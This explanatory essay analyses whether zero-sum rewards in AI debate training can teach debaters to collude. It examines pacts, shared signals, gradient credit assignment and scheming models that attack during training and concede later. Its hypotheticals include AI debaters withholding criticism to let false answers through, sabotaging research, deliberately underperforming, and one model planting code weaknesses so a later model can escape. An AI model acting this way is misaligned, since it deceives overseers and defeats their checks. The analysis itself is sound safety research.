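# Whether zero-sum debate rewards can train debaters to collude

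## How debate training works and what collusion would mean

Debate training is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue over an answer in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and each is rewarded based on how well it convinces the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, and by 2026 researchers were using it to train large language models.

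Debate training depends on the two debaters opposing each other. If they held back their criticisms, the judge would hear no objection to a false answer and might well reward it. Researchers have worried about this since debate was first proposed. It is less clear whether the training itself could teach debaters to collude, or whether they would already have to be inclined to do so.

### Why two AIs should argue

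Irving and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty in supervising AI. For some tasks, a human can show the machine what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the human cannot do the task but can recognize success. In the hardest tasks, the human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle to notice. They propose having a second AI point out the flaw. Since that criticism may also be wrong, the first AI can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement the human judge can evaluate.

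*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software in which one AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which calls an outside library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A human can look up which version the company runs without reading the change.

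The whole proposal rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues state in one line: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical matter, which may hold for some judges and some questions and fail for others. They do support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H be a judge who can only make quick checks. If one AI proposes an answer x to a question q and the judge checks it alone, the test is whether some x exists that H accepts. Add an opponent and the test becomes

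∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, whether some answer x survives every possible reply y. More rounds add more alternations of "some" and "every". With enough rounds, and perfect play on both sides, a quick judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which holds everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

A soft opponent undermines the "every" in that formula, because a debate tests only one reply. Bob, the second debater, supplies it, and if it fails, the judge infers that the others would have failed too. This inference is fair only if Bob chose the best reply he had. Another of the 2018 examples, counting prime numbers, shows how this can go wrong. Alice, the first debater, states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves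 is also false. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. Bob can expose any false total if he plays to win, but if he deliberately picks a half that Alice counted correctly, the judge ends up testing a true statement about one number and the false total stands.

### One episode from start to finish

The judge's verdict changes the debaters through reinforcement learning. A model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An episode is the behaviour that one reward covers. In debate training, it is one debate, from question to verdict.

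In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such episodes at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One episode goes as follows.

1. Alice receives the question. She reasons in private text that neither Bob nor the judge sees, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private as well, and writes a critique under a word limit (50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run).
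3. The judge, a smaller model whose weights stay fixed throughout, reads the question, the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. The algorithm updates the model. Alice and Bob are one model under two sets of instructions, an arrangement called self-play, so the lessons from both roles land on the same weights.

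Training does not use the correct answers, because the method is meant for tasks that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues had the answers but used them only to measure what the training was doing. To train Bob's role, the algorithm samples several critiques of the same solution from Alice, each of which gets its own score. In a longer version of the game, Alice gives a rebuttal before the judge votes.

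Everything after Alice's first solution is used only to determine the reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that at deployment they keep the first solution and discard the rest. They also expect AI to do most of the judging in future, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than a person could read in time.

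Rewards of r and 1 − r always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. In a zero-sum game they would add up to 0. Subtracting one half from each reward converts the first form into the second, so 0.75 and 0.25 become +0.25 and −0.25. This does not change a debater's incentives. Every possible reward falls by the same amount, so the critique that earned the highest reward still does, by the same margin. Kenton and colleagues note that the choice does not affect the game's equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither debater gains by switching alone. Other descriptions of debate use the zero-sum form directly. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, a judge who is 75% confident in one debater gives that debater a small positive reward and the other a small negative one.

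The rewards are exactly zero-sum only for the verdict. Kenton and colleagues also penalize debaters for overly long critiques and badly formatted reasoning, and the opponent does not receive the points they lose.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest together, but chose opposed rewards because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, and two debaters who share a reward could tell lies that agree with each other. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* likewise argues that the zero-sum assumption is critical and that several helpful-looking changes to the rules might break the method.

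### What counts as collusion

Collusion here means that both debaters hold back from exposing each other's errors, and so mislead the judge, because they share an aim or act on a common plan. A debater holds back, or makes a concession, when it leaves out or weakens an attack that would have raised its own reward. A transcript in which Bob raises no objection to Alice's answer does not establish collusion, since several other situations, not all of them harmless, produce the same transcript.

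Bob may agree because Alice is right. The original rules let both debaters give the same answer, and one of the two sets of instructions that Kenton and colleagues wrote for Bob told him to confirm correct solutions. The judge then reaches the right verdict, and neither debater has misled anyone. Bob may still have made a concession. If a minor objection would have swung two of the eight votes, he gave up 0.25 by not raising it. In the experiment, he conceded often early in training and rarely late. Concessions can therefore occur without collusion, and an overseer might even welcome them in this case.

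Bob may also fail to attack because he looked for a flaw and found none. Sometimes he simply misses it. A worse case is an obfuscated argument, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as one that contains a flaw neither debater could find with any feasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how a dishonest debater can build one by breaking an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. The opponent may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where. The judge ends up just as misled as under collusion, but Bob had no attack to withhold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the rules so that Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims and she has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, but this doesn't address the case where Bob would rather not win.

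Bob can also see some flaws that he cannot convey to the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that an argument might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the human judge does not. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they trained Bob separately with the answer key. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. In that position, Bob might drop a true objection and make a weaker one that wins more votes. He would seem to be sparing his opponent, but he would be earning as much reward as he could. Whether he has conceded depends on how much reward the omitted objection would have earned him, not on whether it was true.

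Finally, one debater can fool the judge without any help. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured length, and Bob won on almost every problem. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The debaters were still competing, since each vote Bob gained was one Alice lost, so a misled judge is not a sign of collusion. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie, provided that the pressure on Alice makes her first solution correct, so a lie in the transcript is not a sign of collusion either.

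These cases differ in what Bob knew, what he could have said, and how many votes it would have won, and the judge mostly can't see these differences. There may also be no sign of an agreement, because under self-play the two debaters are copies of one model and can act on a common plan without exchanging a message. A debater might also conspire with the judge. Buhl and colleagues consider a version of this in which an AI that stands in for human judges misrepresents them, perhaps in coordination with the system in training. The definition above excludes conspiracy with the judge, which is a separate problem.

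### Goals within the episode and beyond it

If collusion requires a shared aim, it matters what aims a trained model could have. The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether advanced AIs might behave well during training as a deception. Here, what a model "wants" means what its choices consistently favour.

An on-episode reward-seeker acts only to maximize its reward in the current episode. Suppose Alice's solution contains an error that the judge would accept as one if Bob pointed it out. If Bob is an on-episode reward-seeker, he points it out because doing so earns him reward, and nothing that happens after the verdict affects his choice.

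A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after or outside the current episode. Carlsmith ends the episode at the time horizon that training directly pressures the model to care about. Buhl and colleagues focus on a risk that suggests what such a goal could look like in a debater, in which an AI agent doing research inside an AI company sabotages the research with false results. Suppose Alice proposes such a result and Bob also favours the sabotage. Bob might let the result through and accept a low reward for that debate because his goal lies beyond it. A model with such a goal would not necessarily collude. One participant in the forum discussion *How many alignment techniques presuppose an AI being motivated by the training signal* points out that even seriously misaligned AIs might not prefer colluding with other AIs to working with humans, who can offer payment.

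Scheming is behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, in pursuit of a goal that extends beyond the episode. Some schemers do this specifically to stop training from changing their goals, which Carlsmith calls goal-guarding. Collusion in debate fits the definition of scheming only loosely, because a schemer normally collects high reward to appear well-behaved, while a Bob who deliberately loses a debate gives up reward.

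Brown-Cohen and Kenton hold a view close to the one at issue. They grant that AIs which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, but say that debate training starts with models that are not misaligned enough to do so and trains them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". Buhl and colleagues are more cautious and prefer to avoid defining scheming. They ask instead for evidence that the trained model is not missing out on substantial reward from behaviours it has never tried, and say that nobody yet knows how to obtain this evidence.

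The disputed claim has two parts. The first is that a zero-sum reward given for each episode cannot train debaters to collude, because within any one debate it rewards each debater for exposing the other. The second, inferred from the first, is that any collusion between trained debaters must come from goals that extend beyond the episode. The second does not follow from the first alone, because it also assumes that a model can have no other reason to collude.

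## The argument that a zero-sum reward punishes every concession

The argument that zero-sum rewards cannot teach debaters to collude has three parts: the reward a debater loses by staying silent in one debate, bargains that span many debates, and the training algorithm's effect on the model. The argument applies only where the two debaters' rewards add up to a constant, which is not true of some versions of debate.

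1. In every debate, whatever the debaters write, their rewards add up to 1.
2. Each debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict in that debate.
3. If Alice's answer has a flaw that Bob can explain, the judge gives Bob more votes when he explains it than when he stays silent.
4. So silence lowers Bob's reward, and Alice gains exactly what he loses.
5. No deal between them can leave both better off than attacking would, because every deal splits the same total.
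6. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it scores higher than other replies to the same situation.
7. So training makes Bob more likely to explain the flaw and less likely to stay silent.

The statements up to the point about deals describe the game, and the rest describe the algorithm. Those about the algorithm hold regardless of Bob's motives, because the algorithm responds only to what Bob wrote and how it scored.

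### What silence costs in one debate

Suppose Alice's solution contains a wrong step, Bob has noticed it, and each debater's reward is their share of eight votes from the judge. If Bob points out the step, Alice gets two votes, so her reward is 0.25 and his is 0.75. If he stays silent, she gets seven, so her reward is 0.875 and his is 0.125. Staying silent lowers Bob's reward by 0.625, or five votes, and raises Alice's by the same amount.

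Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the same property into their formal definition of a debate game. A verifier, which stands for the judge and the scoring rules, reads the messages and outputs a number V between −1 and 1. Alice's payoff is V and Bob's is −V. Their payoffs sum to zero for every question and every possible exchange of messages, so nothing the debaters write can increase the total.

The zero-sum rule is only part of the reason a concession lowers Bob's reward. A concession would do so under any scoring rule, since the word means leaving out an attack that would have raised his reward. The zero-sum rule also gives Bob every vote Alice loses, so he gains by finding her flaws. Under this rule, Alice could compensate him for his silence only by giving back everything she gained from it.

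The scoring rule also determines which omissions count as concessions. Suppose a small objection would move one vote, turning a 7–1 defeat for Bob into 6–2. When rewards follow vote shares, as they did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, leaving the objection out lowers Bob's reward by 0.125. If the debater with the most votes took the whole reward, Bob would lose nothing by leaving it out. Irving and colleagues considered graded scores for a different reason. When a debater can only win or lose, one who is behind has a reason to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge. They suggest that the judge could instead give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and give Bob its negative. Such a score would also penalize small concessions.

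### A pact to take turns

Bob might accept a loss in one debate if Alice accepted a loss in the next. Suppose two separate debaters, Carol and Dan, swap roles after every debate, and every first answer contains a flaw like the one above. They agree that whoever plays Bob will stay silent. Each then gets 0.875 as Alice and 0.125 as Bob, an average of 0.5. If both had attacked every time, each would have got 0.25 as Alice and 0.75 as Bob, which also averages 0.5.

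If Dan keeps the pact and Carol breaks it, she gets 0.875 as Alice and 0.75 as Bob. Her average rises to 0.8125 and Dan's falls to 0.1875.

| | Dan attacks when he plays Bob | Dan stays silent when he plays Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Carol attacks when she plays Bob** | Carol 0.5, Dan 0.5 | Carol 0.8125, Dan 0.1875 |
| **Carol stays silent when she plays Bob** | Carol 0.1875, Dan 0.8125 | Carol 0.5, Dan 0.5 |

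Whatever Dan does, Carol averages 0.3125 more by attacking than by staying silent. The same holds if the pair of debates counts as a single episode. To cancel any advantage from speaking first, Irving and colleagues proposed a format like this, in which the judge watches two debates with the roles swapped and decides who did better overall. Carol and Dan could each stay silent in exchange for the other's silence within one episode, but if the overall score is the average of the two debates, each would still gain 0.3125 by attacking.

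The table resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. But in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate do better than two who betray each other. Because they would lose that gain if cooperation broke down, the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating when they play repeatedly.

Dan's threat to retaliate gives Carol no reason to keep their pact. Suppose Carol attacks when it is her turn to concede, and Dan responds by attacking in every debate from then on. Carol gains 0.625 at once. In the next debate she plays Alice, Dan attacks, and she loses 0.625 compared with the pact. In the one after that, she attacks again and gains it back. From the breach onward, her running total is always either 0.625 ahead of what the pact would have given her or level with it. If the rules instead gave each debater a bonus of 0.2 for every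 debate without an objection, the pact would be worth 0.7 to each of them, and retaliation would leave Carol worse off.

Irving and colleagues stated the general result in 2018, when they considered letting debaters use information from past debates. They argue that optimal play stays the same because the games are zero-sum. A strategy that treats each debate as separate, they say, weakly dominates any equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better.

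The zero-sum rule makes the pact pointless for a debater who wants reward, but the pact doesn't lower Carol's or Dan's average reward as long as both keep it. A debater with some other reason to let errors through could therefore join, provided it could rely on its partner.

### Coordinating through a shared signal

The pact requires Carol and Dan to remember whose turn it is to concede. The formal definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use rules this out, because a strategy depends only on the question and the messages exchanged so far in the current debate. Debaters without memory of earlier debates could still coordinate through something they both observe. They might treat the number of letters in the question as a coin toss, with Carol conceding when it is even and Dan when it is odd.

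In some games, a shared signal makes both players better off. A traffic light lets two drivers avoid a crash that neither wants, even though each would rather go first. A zero-sum debate has no outcome that both debaters want to avoid, because any outcome that is bad for one is good for the other.

Suppose Carol and Dan use the letter rule for each pair of debates with swapped roles. On an even question, Carol stays silent and Dan attacks, so she averages 0.1875 and he averages 0.8125. On an odd question the figures are reversed, and over many questions each averages 0.5. But when Carol sees an even question, she knows that following the rule will give her 0.1875 and attacking would give her 0.5. If she wants reward, she has no reason to follow the rule.

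A short proof shows that Carol and Dan cannot both gain from any arrangement, including signals and repetition. By always attacking, each can secure an average of at least 0.5 whatever the other does, so a plan that both would accept must give each at least 0.5. Since their averages add up to 1, the plan gives each exactly 0.5, which they could have had without it.

The proof assumes that the two debaters agree about the odds. If Carol and Dan each expected to make more errors than the other, each would expect to gain from mutual silence, just as two gamblers can both expect to win the same bet. Copies of one model are less likely to disagree this way.

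### How the update favours the attack

Even if a game offers Bob more reward for attacking, the training algorithm may not teach the model to attack. The argument is therefore incomplete without an account of how the algorithm updates the model.

Kenton and colleagues use a scheme they call prefix-then-diverge. For each training question, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random, plays the debate once up to that turn, and holds that text fixed. It then samples several independent replies at the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to its own verdict. Only the replies at the chosen turn contribute to the update. In the two-turn game, about half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob.

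Their reinforcement learning algorithm is proprietary, but a common textbook rule shows how such a comparison can work:

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | context)

Here yᵢ is a sampled reply, rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ is the group's average reward. π(yᵢ | context) is the probability that the model gives this reply, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the reply more likely. Training makes replies with rewards above the group average more likely and those below it less likely.

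Suppose the algorithm samples four of Bob's critiques of Alice's flawed solution. In one, Bob exposes the flaw and earns 0.75. In the other three he stays silent about it and earns 0.125 each. The attack scores 0.46875 above the average of 0.28125 and each silent critique scores 0.15625 below it, so the update moves Bob towards attacking. All four critiques respond to the same solution, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the quality of Alice's work affects the comparison. The group must contain an attack, because four silent critiques would all score the same and Bob would learn nothing from them.

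This comparison also undermines the turn-taking pact. When Carol stays silent as Bob and earns 0.125, the algorithm compares her silence with other critiques of the same solution. The 0.875 she later earns as Alice counts only towards the solution she writes then. So although the pact doesn't lower her average reward, the algorithm still favors the attack over her silence whenever one of the sampled critiques attacks and scores better.

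The judge's votes add noise to the reward. If each of eight independent votes has a 75% chance of going to Bob, his reward will vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A gap of 0.625 is easy to detect despite this noise. A gap of 0.125 often isn't, and in any one comparison the critique with the extra objection may well score lower than the one without it. The noise averages out over many comparisons, so training still penalizes small concessions, but it should remove them more slowly than large ones.

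### When one model plays both roles

Self-play seems to be a problem for this account, because a model that plays both debaters collects both rewards, which always add up to 1. The total is 0.25 + 0.75 if Bob attacks and 0.875 + 0.125 if he stays silent. If the algorithm credited the whole transcript with this total, every transcript would score exactly the group average, and the model would learn neither to attack nor to concede from the verdicts.

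The training algorithm penalizes concessions because it credits each turn with the reward of its own role. Bob's critique gets Bob's reward, and Alice's solution gets Alice's, as does her rebuttal in the longer game that Kenton and colleagues ran. This way of assigning credit creates the rivalry between the debaters, which doesn't require two models with separate interests.

Irving and colleagues also describe a variant where each debater can see the other's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They specify that training should treat activations from earlier turns as constants, because otherwise the algorithm could adjust Alice's internal computations to change what Bob does.

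Even with credit assigned this way, a concession by one debater raises the other's reward, and the algorithm trains that other debater too. Suppose a certain phrase in Alice's flawed solutions tends to make Bob stay silent. If one of four sampled solutions contains the phrase, it earns 0.875 while the other three earn 0.25 each. It therefore beats the group average by 0.46875, the same advantage that Bob's lone attack had among three silent critiques. Training can thus push Alice to seek concessions as strongly as it pushes Bob to refuse them.

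A supporter can reply that once Bob learns to attack despite the phrase, Alice gains nothing by using it. That seems right as long as Bob keeps learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did no better with a critic whose weights stayed fixed than with no critic. They also acknowledge that when both roles share one set of weights, learning in one role may interfere with learning in the other.

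### Incentives, selection and where training ends up

The argument can seem to establish three different conclusions: that debaters have no incentive to collude, that training selects against collusion, and that collusion cannot persist. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Whether debaters have an incentive to collude depends on the game and on what they want. A debater that cares only about the current debate loses by conceding. One that cares about its total reward over many debates gains nothing from any pact its partner would also accept. If a debater cares about something else, such as whether a particular false answer gets through, the reward from the verdict is only part of what it stands to gain or lose, so that reward alone doesn't determine whether it has an incentive to collude.

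Whether training selects against collusion depends on the algorithm. Even if Bob stays silent because he wants the false answer to win, his silence earns less reward than an attack on the same solution. Training selects against that silence only if attacks appear among the sampled replies, the judge credits them, and each turn gets the reward for the role that produced it.

Training can fail to select for behaviour that a debater has an incentive to choose, and can even select against it. If the algorithm credited every transcript with the total reward, Bob would still earn a higher reward in the game for attacking, but training would not select for attacks. A Bob who favours false answers has a reason to collude, but training can still select against collusion.

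The claim that collusion cannot persist has much less support, because it depends on where training ends up. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably converge to optimal play. They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying. Transcripts from that period might look like collusion, although neither debater would be holding anything back. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles but is not guaranteed to. Kenton and colleagues, who cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, saw no clear cycling.

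Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers almost every question correctly at equilibrium in their version of the game, provided the problem and the debaters meet certain conditions. The theorem allows each debater to fall short of its best possible average payoff, but only by less than

α = ε / ρ^(d+1).

Here Alice's error rate stays below 5ε, d is the number of levels at which she can break a claim into subclaims, and ρ measures how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the main claim. In the paper's example, a majority vote among drug studies of which two-thirds are favourable, ρ = 4. With that value, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theorem applies only if training leaves Bob within about 0.00004 of his best play. According to the paper, standard methods that converge to the right kind of equilibrium would be enough, and the guarantee depends on that convergence.

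Payoffs in this game are averaged over questions, so rare concessions barely lower them. In the running example, if Bob concedes on one question in a thousand, he loses 0.625 each time but only 0.000625 on average. Even a debater very close to its best average payoff could therefore be conceding on a few questions. This may hardly matter for everyday errors, but the average is a poor guide for an overseer worried about a handful of sabotaged answers.

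Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. If her arguments do not hold up, her payoff should fall below a known threshold. But this test works only if Bob plays close to his best. When he concedes, Alice's payoff rises, and it could then exceed the threshold even if her answers are false.

### What the Google DeepMind team claims

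Kenton and colleagues discuss collusion in a closing note to their August 2026 blog post on their experiment. They write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. They contrast debate training with control, which refers to safeguards for AIs that may already be misaligned and could therefore collude easily. Their claim that debate training "locally precludes collusion" applies only to models that are not misaligned enough to collude when training starts.

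This claim is weaker than the claim that collusion cannot persist. The note does not define "locally", but the word seems to refer to models close to where training starts. If a model that usually attacks begins to concede now and then, its sampled replies will include both attacks and concessions, and comparing them will push the model back towards attacking.

The textbook rule also suggests why the starting model matters. If Bob attacks with probability p, the average push towards attacking is proportional to 0.625 × p(1 − p). The push always favours attacking, but it is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. The condition on the starting model excludes debaters that already concede consistently, for which the selection argument is weakest. The note doesn't propose a test for whether a model meets this condition.

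Irving and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they discussed debaters that might manipulate the judge. A system could be safe because the debaters stay honest throughout training, or because debate corrects even a large and sudden departure from honesty. They thought a system that relies only on the debaters staying honest is probably not stable under large disturbances.

When debate is used only to check finished models, the scores don't update the models' weights. Bob's silence may still score 0.125 instead of 0.75, but the lower score won't train him to speak up, so a debater with a reason to let an error through can do so without training discouraging it. Any resistance to collusion has to come from the model's goals or from habits it learned earlier. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who wants to use debate for control should first train the models on debate,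 then sometimes run full debates at test time to catch bad behaviour. This assumes that a model that learned to attack in training will keep attacking when its score no longer affects its weights.

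## The claim that collusion needs goals beyond the episode

A debater might still fail to point out its opponent's errors after long debate training. Staying silent lowers its reward, so supporters of the argument infer that the model has a goal that winning the debate does not serve, and that it hid this goal while training could still change it. On this view, collusion between trained debaters is a form of scheming.

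The reasoning has six steps.

1. Bob sees a flaw in Alice's solution and knows that he would earn more by pointing it out.
2. He stays silent, so he prefers something else to the extra reward.
3. Within the debate he has nothing to gain except reward.
4. Whatever he prefers therefore lies outside the debate, and he has a beyond-episode goal.
5. If he had stayed silent during training, training would have broken the habit. So he attacked then and held back later.
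6. A model that behaves well in training in order to serve such a goal later is a schemer.

We can't infer from Bob's silence that he has a goal outside the debate if he could have a reason to hold back that lies entirely within it. The step about training also fails if the debaters never tried the attack during training.

The last step also needs a qualification, because a schemer by definition seeks power. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that earns high reward because it wants the humans who developed it to get pay rises. This AI has a goal beyond the episode, but it isn't trying to empower itself or any other AI. A debater with a goal like that could collude without being a schemer.

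Supporters of this claim can say that worries about collusion anthropomorphize training. People in a prisoner's dilemma might find a way to trust each other, but an algorithm that rewards betrayal in every round produces models that betray. The exception would be a model that has come to pursue its own goals, which could happen under any training method. If this reasoning holds, collusion is not a problem specific to debate. The remedy would then be whatever works against scheming generally, and changing the rules of debate would add little.

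### Three debaters and one flaw

Suppose three models play Bob against the same flawed solution, with the same rewards as before. Reward-seeking Bob wants only the reward from the current debate. Impatient Bob wants the false answer to be accepted because it serves a goal beyond the episode, and he acts on that goal immediately. Patient Bob has the same goal but expects training to change him if he shows it, so he waits.

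| | In training | What training does | When he expects no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking Bob | Attacks, earns 0.75 | Strengthens the attack | Attacks if the verdict still counts as reward for him |
| Impatient Bob | Stays silent, earns 0.125 | Weakens the silence and perhaps the goal | Stays silent if the goal has survived |
| Patient Bob | Attacks, earns 0.75 | Strengthens the attack and may leave the goal alone | May stay silent |

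Patient Bob is goal-guarding, and a simple inequality describes his choice. Let g be how far his silence would advance his goal, L how far a correction by training would set it back, and p the chance that this debate leads to such a correction. Silence pays for him when

g > pL.

If L is a thousand times g, the debater stays silent only when it thinks the chance of correction is below one in a thousand. An overseer can therefore discourage this silence by keeping the debater unsure which debates are used for training.

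If one false answer would secure the goal for good, g might exceed L, and patient Bob would then concede even in training. L probably also shrinks towards the end of training, because few updates remain that could change him.

An overseer who reads ten thousand training debates and finds an attack on every flaw can be fairly sure that impatient Bob did not write them. But reward-seeking Bob and patient Bob would both have produced the same transcripts, so the transcripts are not evidence for one over the other, however many the overseer reads.

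The same ambiguity affects research on reward-seeking. On its alignment blog, OpenAI uses the term for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. When people first looked at the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 late in its training, a common reaction was that its only goal was reward in the current episode and that it was therefore less worrying. The reasoning could not establish this, because a model with a further goal might have reasoned the same way.

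Bob's private reasoning may not settle the matter either. A model that began earning reward to serve a later goal has little need to think about that goal in each debate. Pursuing reward directly works, so training could strengthen this shortcut until the original motive rarely appears in the reasoning.

Tests outside debate might reveal more. For example, a developer could reward Bob for misbehaving. Reward-seeking Bob would probably misbehave, because he has no stake in whether anyone deploys him. Patient Bob might refuse, since misbehaving could expose him. But a well-meaning model would also refuse, so the test can catch a reward-seeker but can't show that a model that refuses is well-meaning.

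It matters whether the overseer's debaters have goals beyond the episode. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open problem whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. According to the paper, the strongest reason to think they are applies to models that please their overseers now in order to accomplish something else later.

It is also unclear whether today's models resemble reward-seeking Bob when nobody is grading them. In the discussion of *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that an unconditional on-episode reward-seeker would be far less useful in everyday work than current models are, because it would keep trying strategies that earned reward only in training. Another participant objects that this gives too much weight to personal experience. If the first is right, a debater's behavior outside training depends on something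 besides wanting reward, and the table's top row may describe few real models.

### Where such goals could come from

Impatient or patient Bob can exist only if a model acquires a goal that no single debate rewards. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. In one, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to playing along with training, and the model later realizes that playing along would serve the goal. In the other, training creates the goal because a model that has it will play along and score well.

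His example of a goal that arises by itself is a model trained to collect gold coins. Early on, the model doesn't know that other episodes exist, so "get gold coins over all time" and "get gold coins in this episode" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour either goal. Once the model has situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is in training and how training works, it may see that the way to get the most coins over all time is to get through training unchanged. A goal can also arise after the model has situational awareness, as when a scientific AI develops the goal of understanding as much of the universe as it can.

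Something similar could happen in debate about software. A model that plays Alice might come to want its code accepted into the company's program, whether in this debate or another. This goal doesn't lower its reward when it plays Alice. But when it plays Bob and reviews code written by a copy of itself, the same goal gives it a reason to overlook a bug. Self-play trains both roles, so the conflict between the goal and Bob's role should show up quickly.

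Carlsmith thinks goals may lack time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem need not stop caring about the solution after the five minutes. Models may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, and a goal bounded in those units could still extend past the end of the episode in calendar time. A model might also start with a mix of habits and impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it tries to make sense of them. He is wary of relying on this last idea, since many reflective humans still choose short-term goals.

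However, training never directly pushes a model to care about what happens after the episode, and it penalizes such a goal whenever the goal lowers the model's reward. For example, the mathematics model scores badly if it spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century.

The route in which training creates the goal is harder to assess. Suppose a model's curiosity sometimes distracts it from its task, and training is about to correct this. Training could make the model care about the task, or it could extend the model's curiosity far into the future, so that it does the task well in order to survive and satisfy its curiosity later. Either change would raise reward. But training proceeds by small changes to the weights, each of which has to help, and Carlsmith doubts that such changes can turn short-term curiosity into a long-term goal. Similarly,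 no tiny change to the brain of a man who wants to spend the evening with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because people have misjudged before what many small steps can achieve, as with the evolution of eyes.

In debate, this second route would produce patient Bob and never impatient Bob, since training would extend the goal only if that made him attack better. The zero-sum reward does not protect against this, because it penalizes silence and a schemer who attacks hard is not silent.

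A debater could bring long-term goals into the debate from other training. Supporters might reply that debates are short, and that training on short episodes should teach a model to seek short-term reward. That is a fair point about debate training alone, but the same model may also be trained on tasks that run for days, which may give it more practice in reasoning about distant consequences. Some training even aims at long horizons. For example, a company might reward decisions that look good for its long-term profit, and the highest-scoring model could be one that really cares about long-term profit.

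### How debaters could come to share an aim

Collusion requires that Alice share Bob's goal or that the two act on a common plan. Carlsmith's report also discusses how AIs might come to work together, though mostly in a takeover.

One possibility is a bargain between AIs with different goals. In a scenario he discusses, an AI whose goal is paperclips inspects the code of an AI whose goal is staples and finds a commitment to share the proceeds of a takeover. If the AIs are neural networks, the staple AI would have to write the commitment into its own weights and the paperclip AI would have to read it there, probably by methods hidden from humans. He considers these strong assumptions for systems only somewhat more capable than people.

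AIs might also try to bargain without meeting. GPT-6 could plant a weakness in some code so that GPT-8 can escape later, hoping that GPT-8 will return the favour. By the time GPT-8 can use the weakness, it no longer needs GPT-6 and could refuse. Under some decision theories, GPT-8 should keep such a bargain anyway if each AI can predict the other well enough. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but thinks other writers assume too quickly that it will work.

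He worries more about AIs that already have similar values. If GPT-6 expects GPT-8 to share its values, it can help GPT-8 without making a deal. Models with similar architectures and training data might well end up with similar values, although different training could also make their values diverge.

In self-play, the debaters are copies of the same model, so if one has a goal beyond the episode, the other very likely has it too. The turn-taking pact in the previous section worked only if each debater could rely on its partner, and Bob can predict a copy of himself about as well as he can predict anyone. Copies with a shared goal therefore don't need to bargain, but they still need a reason to prefer the false answer to the reward for exposing it, which their similarity doesn't provide.

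Shared values also weaken the link between collusion and goal-guarding. If Bob trusts later models to want what he wants, it matters less to him whether training changes his own goal. L in the inequality therefore falls, and he may concede during training. Carlsmith notes in his report that such a model might be more willing to underperform deliberately. An overseer has a better chance of noticing Bob's collusion in this case, since his concessions appear in training and lower his reward there. This case also doesn't fit the six-step argument, in which a colluding debater has behaved well in training.

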